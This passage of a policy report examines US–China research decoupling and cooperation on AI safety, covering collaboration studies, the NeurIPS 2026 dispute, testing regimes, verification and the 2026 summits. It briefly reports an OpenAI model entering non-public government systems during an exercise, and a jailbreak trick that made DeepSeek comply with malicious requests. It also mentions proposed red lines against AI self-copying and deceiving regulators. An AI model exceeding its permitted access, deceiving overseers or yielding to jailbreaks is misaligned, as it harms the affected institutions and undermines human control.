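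The other explanation is that China needs foreign partners less. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) reports that China's annual output in all fields grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while papers with only Chinese institutions grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, even as their share of the total fell from 23 to 18 percent. Citations of the purely Chinese papers, adjusted for field and year, also rose, from 15 percent below the world average to roughly equal to it.

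Wagner then compared fields. China's international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar subjects, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security policy were driving researchers apart, international work should have fallen most in subjects with military uses. She thinks researchers kept their most valuable partnerships and changed how they described them. In a preliminary sample of computer science papers with Chinese authors, words associated with security became less common in titles and abstracts, while becoming more common worldwide.

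Wagner's findings are good evidence that a fall in the international share is not always a retreat. They are weaker evidence about the United States, because Wagner counts foreign partners of all nationalities together. If a Chinese computer scientist replaces an American co-author with one in Saudi Arabia, Wagner's figures don't change, and ASPI found that China's ties with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Iran grew as its ties with the United States weakened. Wagner makes no causal estimate.

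### What the China Initiative changed

The best causal study is *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). It compares 23,662 researchers in China who relied heavily on American co-authors in 2008–2012 but had no European ones with 17,858 who relied heavily on European co-authors but had no American ones. Both groups faced the same changes in Chinese science, but the American restrictions of 2018 directly affected only the first. If the groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, the gap that opened between them after 2018 measures the effect of the restrictions.

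The first group's papers with American co-authors fell by about 7 percent compared with the second group's papers with Europeans. Its total output fell by only around 1 percent, but its citations fell by 6 percent and its papers in top journals by about 9 percent. Researchers found new partners in other countries who had weaker citation records. The largest losses were among the most cited researchers and in fields that Americans dominate.

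Aghion and colleagues also found that the first group became less likely to work with new American partners and more likely to continue with long-standing ones. This suggests that much of the decline comes from partnerships that never started. Established teams kept publishing, which helps explain why joint papers did not collapse in 2019.

There are some reasons for caution. The study calls its shock the China Initiative, but the shock includes all the American restrictions of 2018. The study covers all the natural sciences and engineering, and it measures quality partly by journals, whereas much of the best AI research appears at conferences. The two groups followed parallel trends before 2018 only after the researchers adjusted for differences such as field and seniority. But they also repeated the analysis as if the shock had happened in 2010 and found no similar break.

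American restrictions reduced collaboration but explain only part of the separation. The growth of China's research output explains much of the fall in the share of its papers with foreign co-authors, and the divergence in AI that Gallo and colleagues measured began more than a decade before the China Initiative. Policy better explains why the volume of joint work with Americans in particular began to fall around 2019.

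### The cost of working apart

CSET found that 33 percent of China's internationally co-authored papers from 2010 to 2022 were in the top tenth by citations, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. Part of the gap arises because researchers at leading Chinese laboratories find foreign partners more easily, and many of their papers would have attracted citations anyway. International papers also often have more authors, whose colleagues in several countries hear about the work. The CSET figures cover all fields and all foreign partners, so they don't measure the value of American partners to Chinese AI.

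In *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues tried to deal with selection by matching joint AI papers with similar papers that researchers in each country had written without the other. The joint papers had more impact. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can only account for differences that appear in the data. For example, if two teams have similar publication records, the one with the better idea may still be more likely to attract a partner abroad.

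The 6 percent loss of citations in the Aghion study is a better measure of the harm to an affected Chinese researcher than CSET's threefold gap, which might suggest a far larger loss. The national effect can still be substantial in top journals. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that China would have published about 72,000 papers in these journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if those collaborations had not been lost. China's total output was only about 4 percent lower than it would have been, and the upward trend continued.

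The tensions also hurt American scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The first group remained more productive, but after the NIH investigations began, its publications fell by 2.1 percent and its citations by 10.1 percent relative to the second group's. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that after 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than comparable colleagues. Many changed topics to limit the damage, but this did not protect scientists of Asian descent or those in the most sensitive fields.

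Supporters of tighter rules would say that security justifies this loss. ASPI sees the decline in joint work as a sign that policies against the exploitation of research are having an effect, but it also warns that allied countries could isolate themselves from new centres of innovation. Citations can't show whether the restrictions are justified, because they don't measure how much military knowledge a restriction kept from China.

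Co-authorship figures understate how far Britain has withdrawn from funding joint research with China. Spending on joint projects by UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, while ASPI found that the intensity of British collaboration with China had only levelled off. Collaboration may still decline, since existing projects can go on producing papers for years.

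### Where AI researchers work

Co-authorship data classify researchers by where they work, so a paper by Tsinghua graduates at Stanford counts as American. Counts of joint papers therefore don't include the connections that migration creates between the two research communities.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traced the careers of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors. It found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the United States had led China by 46 percent to 27 percent. Of the 2025 authors, 57 percent had a first degree from a Chinese university, compared with 13 percent from an American one.

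In 2025, 69 percent of the Chinese-trained researchers worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this is due to jobs in China's growing AI industry and to American visa limits. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

Yet the Chinese-trained share of the American AI workforce also rose by 4 percentage points. For every American-trained researcher working in China, there were 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, likewise describe American strength in AI as lasting and built on Chinese talent. Both trends could continue for a while because China produces so many researchers. But if the proportion who leave keeps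 falling, American laboratories will eventually have fewer to recruit, and the personal ties that often lead to joint papers will weaken.

### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to exclude many Chinese companies. US law bars the foundation that runs the conference from providing services, including peer review and publishing, to people and organisations on the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals. But the handbook linked to a search tool that covered a much wider range of US restrictions, including ones on Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. It therefore seemed to exclude these companies' employees and anyone who wrote papers with them.

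The China Computer Federation called on researchers to withhold papers and reviews. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST stopped funding trips to the conference and redirected the money to domestic meetings and to foreign ones that respect Chinese academics.

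NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and apologised for the alarm (*2026 Conference*, 2026). The corrected policy excludes only those on the narrower list and their affiliates, as the law requires.

The correction did not end the boycott. CAST still will not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assesses scientists, which gives Chinese researchers a career reason to publish elsewhere. A former area chair, a senior researcher who oversaw reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because submitting might look politically incorrect. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." Chinese scientific bodies began asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how to make those conferences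 more competitive.

Foreigners could attend a strong domestic conference and read its papers, so it would not by itself divide the field. The greater risk is that hiring committees in each country start to discount work presented in the other. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group among its organisers. Its list of authors will give the first good measure of how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

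## What the split means for cooperation on AI safety

A Chinese researcher who avoids an American conference can still read its papers. Governments that want to warn each other about a dangerous AI system, or check each other's promises, need more than published work. Many people therefore worry that decoupling will make AI less safe. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Export controls and research restrictions reduce contact and trust between the United States and China.
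2. Joint tests, incident warnings and verification need both contact and trust.
3. Without them, the two countries' safety rules diverge and neither side believes the other's assurances.
4. This makes accidents more likely and gives each country a reason to race.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that poor relations between the United States and China were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks.

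### Contact since the chip controls

American restrictions reduced joint research, but official contact on AI grew after the chip controls of October 2022. AI first became a summit topic for Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls probably did not cause this growth in contact, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after them and gave both governments something new to discuss.

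Some export controls affect people who work on AI safety. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series for scientists. The participants proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without permission or deceiving regulators. A year later the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List. It had already listed Zhipu, the only Chinese company that originally signed the safety commitments AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. Americans can still talk to both organisations, but they may need a licence for a joint test if it involves sending them controlled software or technical data.

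Beijing has also cut contact over disputes unrelated to chips. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI dialogue could end over a similar dispute even if Washington dropped every chip control.

### Who tests the models, and for what

The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It works through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. It mainly tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. An executive order of June 2026 also emphasises cyber defence, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A 2025 California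 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

China's national rules are stricter about ordinary chatbots. Since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Under the standard, companies must ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable.

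A model could pass one country's tests and fail the other's. A Chinese state-linked institute has tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. American evaluators are more likely to test whether a model gives a would-be weapon maker help that he could not find on the internet. For example, a model might pass the first kind of test by refusing to print a recipe for a nerve agent, but fail the second by helping a user fix a failed synthesis that he described in neutral terms. A Chinese government-backed framework published in September 2025 has narrowed the difference by listing weapons misuse and loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is guidance and does not require companies to test for either.

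The China AI Safety and Development Association, CAISI's apparent natural partner, does not test models for the government as CAISI does. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes founded in February 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment concluded that year that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions. The regulator that enforces China's rules does have power over companies, but much of its work is political censorship, which American officials would not want to help with.

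CAISI is an awkward partner for China too, because part of its job is to look for weaknesses in foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is important safety information for DeepSeek's users, but the Commerce Department also used the report to argue against relying on Chinese AI, so Beijing has reason to see the tests as partly commercial.

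### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the two countries' policies. Two of its authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method discussed. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak and settled disagreements by discussion.

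A comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong overlap on making systems reliable, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and outside experts. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, liability and the disclosure of information. Agreement was therefore strongest on fairly general aims, which does not ensure that the two governments will act together on specific dangers, such as a model that helps terrorists.

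The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive branch documents, while 115 of the 241 Chinese ones came from company documents. Some of the differences may therefore be between governments and companies rather than between countries. The American sample also drew heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The study compared what organisations wrote, which may differ from what they enforce.

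The Chinese company Tencent discussed American model evaluations in a white paper, apparently because its staff had read about them. This gives a reason to doubt that safety rules must diverge when officials do not talk, since ideas about testing can spread between the two countries through publications. But readers cannot tell from a publication whether the other side actually ran the tests it described.

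### Which joint work carries the least risk

Some joint safety work could itself be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways it could harm a participant. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They applied these concerns to four kinds of work:

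| Joint work | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware or security, and a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner may use the computers or software to build stronger models |
| Evaluation methods | Techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities may help the rival, and tests may reveal military secrets |

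Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the least risky. To verify a claim, an inspector only has to check what the other side has already stated, such as that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset. An evaluation, by contrast, might uncover abilities that the developer did not know about and that a rival could copy. Countries can also agree in advance on what an inspector may see, as the Open Skies Treaty did for military surveillance flights by limiting the resolution of the cameras. To make hidden flaws in verification software easier to find, the partners could develop it in public and pay outsiders to look for them.

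Protocols are safer if they only record what both sides already know. For example, the two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident without either one handing over a model.

These are expert judgements about risk, and the paper does not measure the benefits. A protocol may be easy to agree on because it changes very little. Many verification methods for AI are also at an early stage, so the two countries would have to develop them before relying on them.

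### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union were much more separated in the 1980s than the United States and China are now. They traded little, and a Western embargo restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. Yet in 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the explosion's power from the wave's speed. They ran the experiment in Nevada in August and in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The two countries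 agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year.

The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that separated rivals cannot cooperate. It also shows that verification needs less trust than that idea implies. Each side wanted its own instruments at the other's site because it did not trust the other. But earlier contact did matter. In 1986 a group of private American scientists had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site, so Americans and Soviets already had some experience of working together.

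The analogy with AI is weak in several ways. The Americans and Soviets had a signed limit and knew which number to measure. No such limit exists for AI, and no single number measures how dangerous a model is. The computing power used in training is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but each year developers get more capable models from the same amount of it. Governments also owned the bombs and the test sites, whereas private companies develop most frontier models and can copy them to another data centre in hours. By 1988, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. The experiment followed a political thaw, so it doesn't show whether similar work is possible without one.

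### The 2026 summits

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that they had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it informally. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the statements.

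In early September, Reuters expected the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting on trade at which they also discussed AI. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

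After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, but their accounts differ slightly. The White House statement, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials kept using "AI". If American officials later reserve "super intelligence" for the most advanced models, the two sides might disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

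On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

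It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since the Washington summit. The phrase "next exchange" suggests that both governments count the September talks in New York as the first. They had not announced a date for another session by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but the Chinese account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

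The governments have disclosed even less about the incident channel. By mid-November they had not said who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be before one side warned the other, or what should happen next. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is a realistic danger. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the US government was responsible.

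In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend narrow talks in which the two countries exchange technical practices and leave out export controls. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because they think the 2024 Geneva talks gave these groups the wrong roles. Their plan fits American policy, since Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China wants more international institutions and led the founding of WAICO. This disagreement would remain even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted, because the Trump administration opposes international AI regulation in general.

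### Chip controls as safety policy

Some supporters of chip controls believe they make AI safer. If American companies are well ahead, they can delay a model to test it without losing first place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman slowed his company's work the same month. Neither waited for a binding agreement with China, so distrust does not always lead to a faster race. But Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and a lead helps safety only if companies use the extra time for it.

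The controls might also give Washington bargaining power. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies use their advantage in chips to stay ahead and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for cooperation. His company competes with Chinese labs, so it benefits from the controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) finds that Beijing wants to prevent new export controls, which suggests that it would value an American promise not to add any.

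Export controls work as a bargaining tool only if Beijing thinks Washington might lift them. Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" gave it little reason to think so. Negotiators also cannot trade the controls for safety commitments if they leave export controls out of the talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Permission to buy finished chips is a weaker offer now that Beijing restricts the use of chips such as the H200. Access to chipmaking machines or rented computing power would probably be a stronger one, but it would also do more to help China catch up.

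Many Chinese commentators doubt that Washington's interest in safety is sincere. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, state media and other commentators attributed the American request for AI talks to a fear of losing the race and expected tighter controls to follow. Washington did tighten controls, with a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies that took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful after the May summit. They saw good long-term prospects for cooperation on AI and thought the meeting had made discussion of it more practical, even though competition was intensifying.

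So far, Chinese suspicion has not stopped Beijing from agreeing to talks. It may matter more if the talks reach verification, because a Chinese official who thinks America's real aim is to hold China back will probably see a data-centre inspection as spying. American officials may have the same worry about Chinese inspectors.

Even a successful agreement between the two countries might not cover enough of the world's AI. Chatham House argues that the industry may become multipolar, in which case safety would involve more than two governments. If France or a Gulf state trained a frontier model, a warning channel between Washington and Beijing would not reach the people running it.
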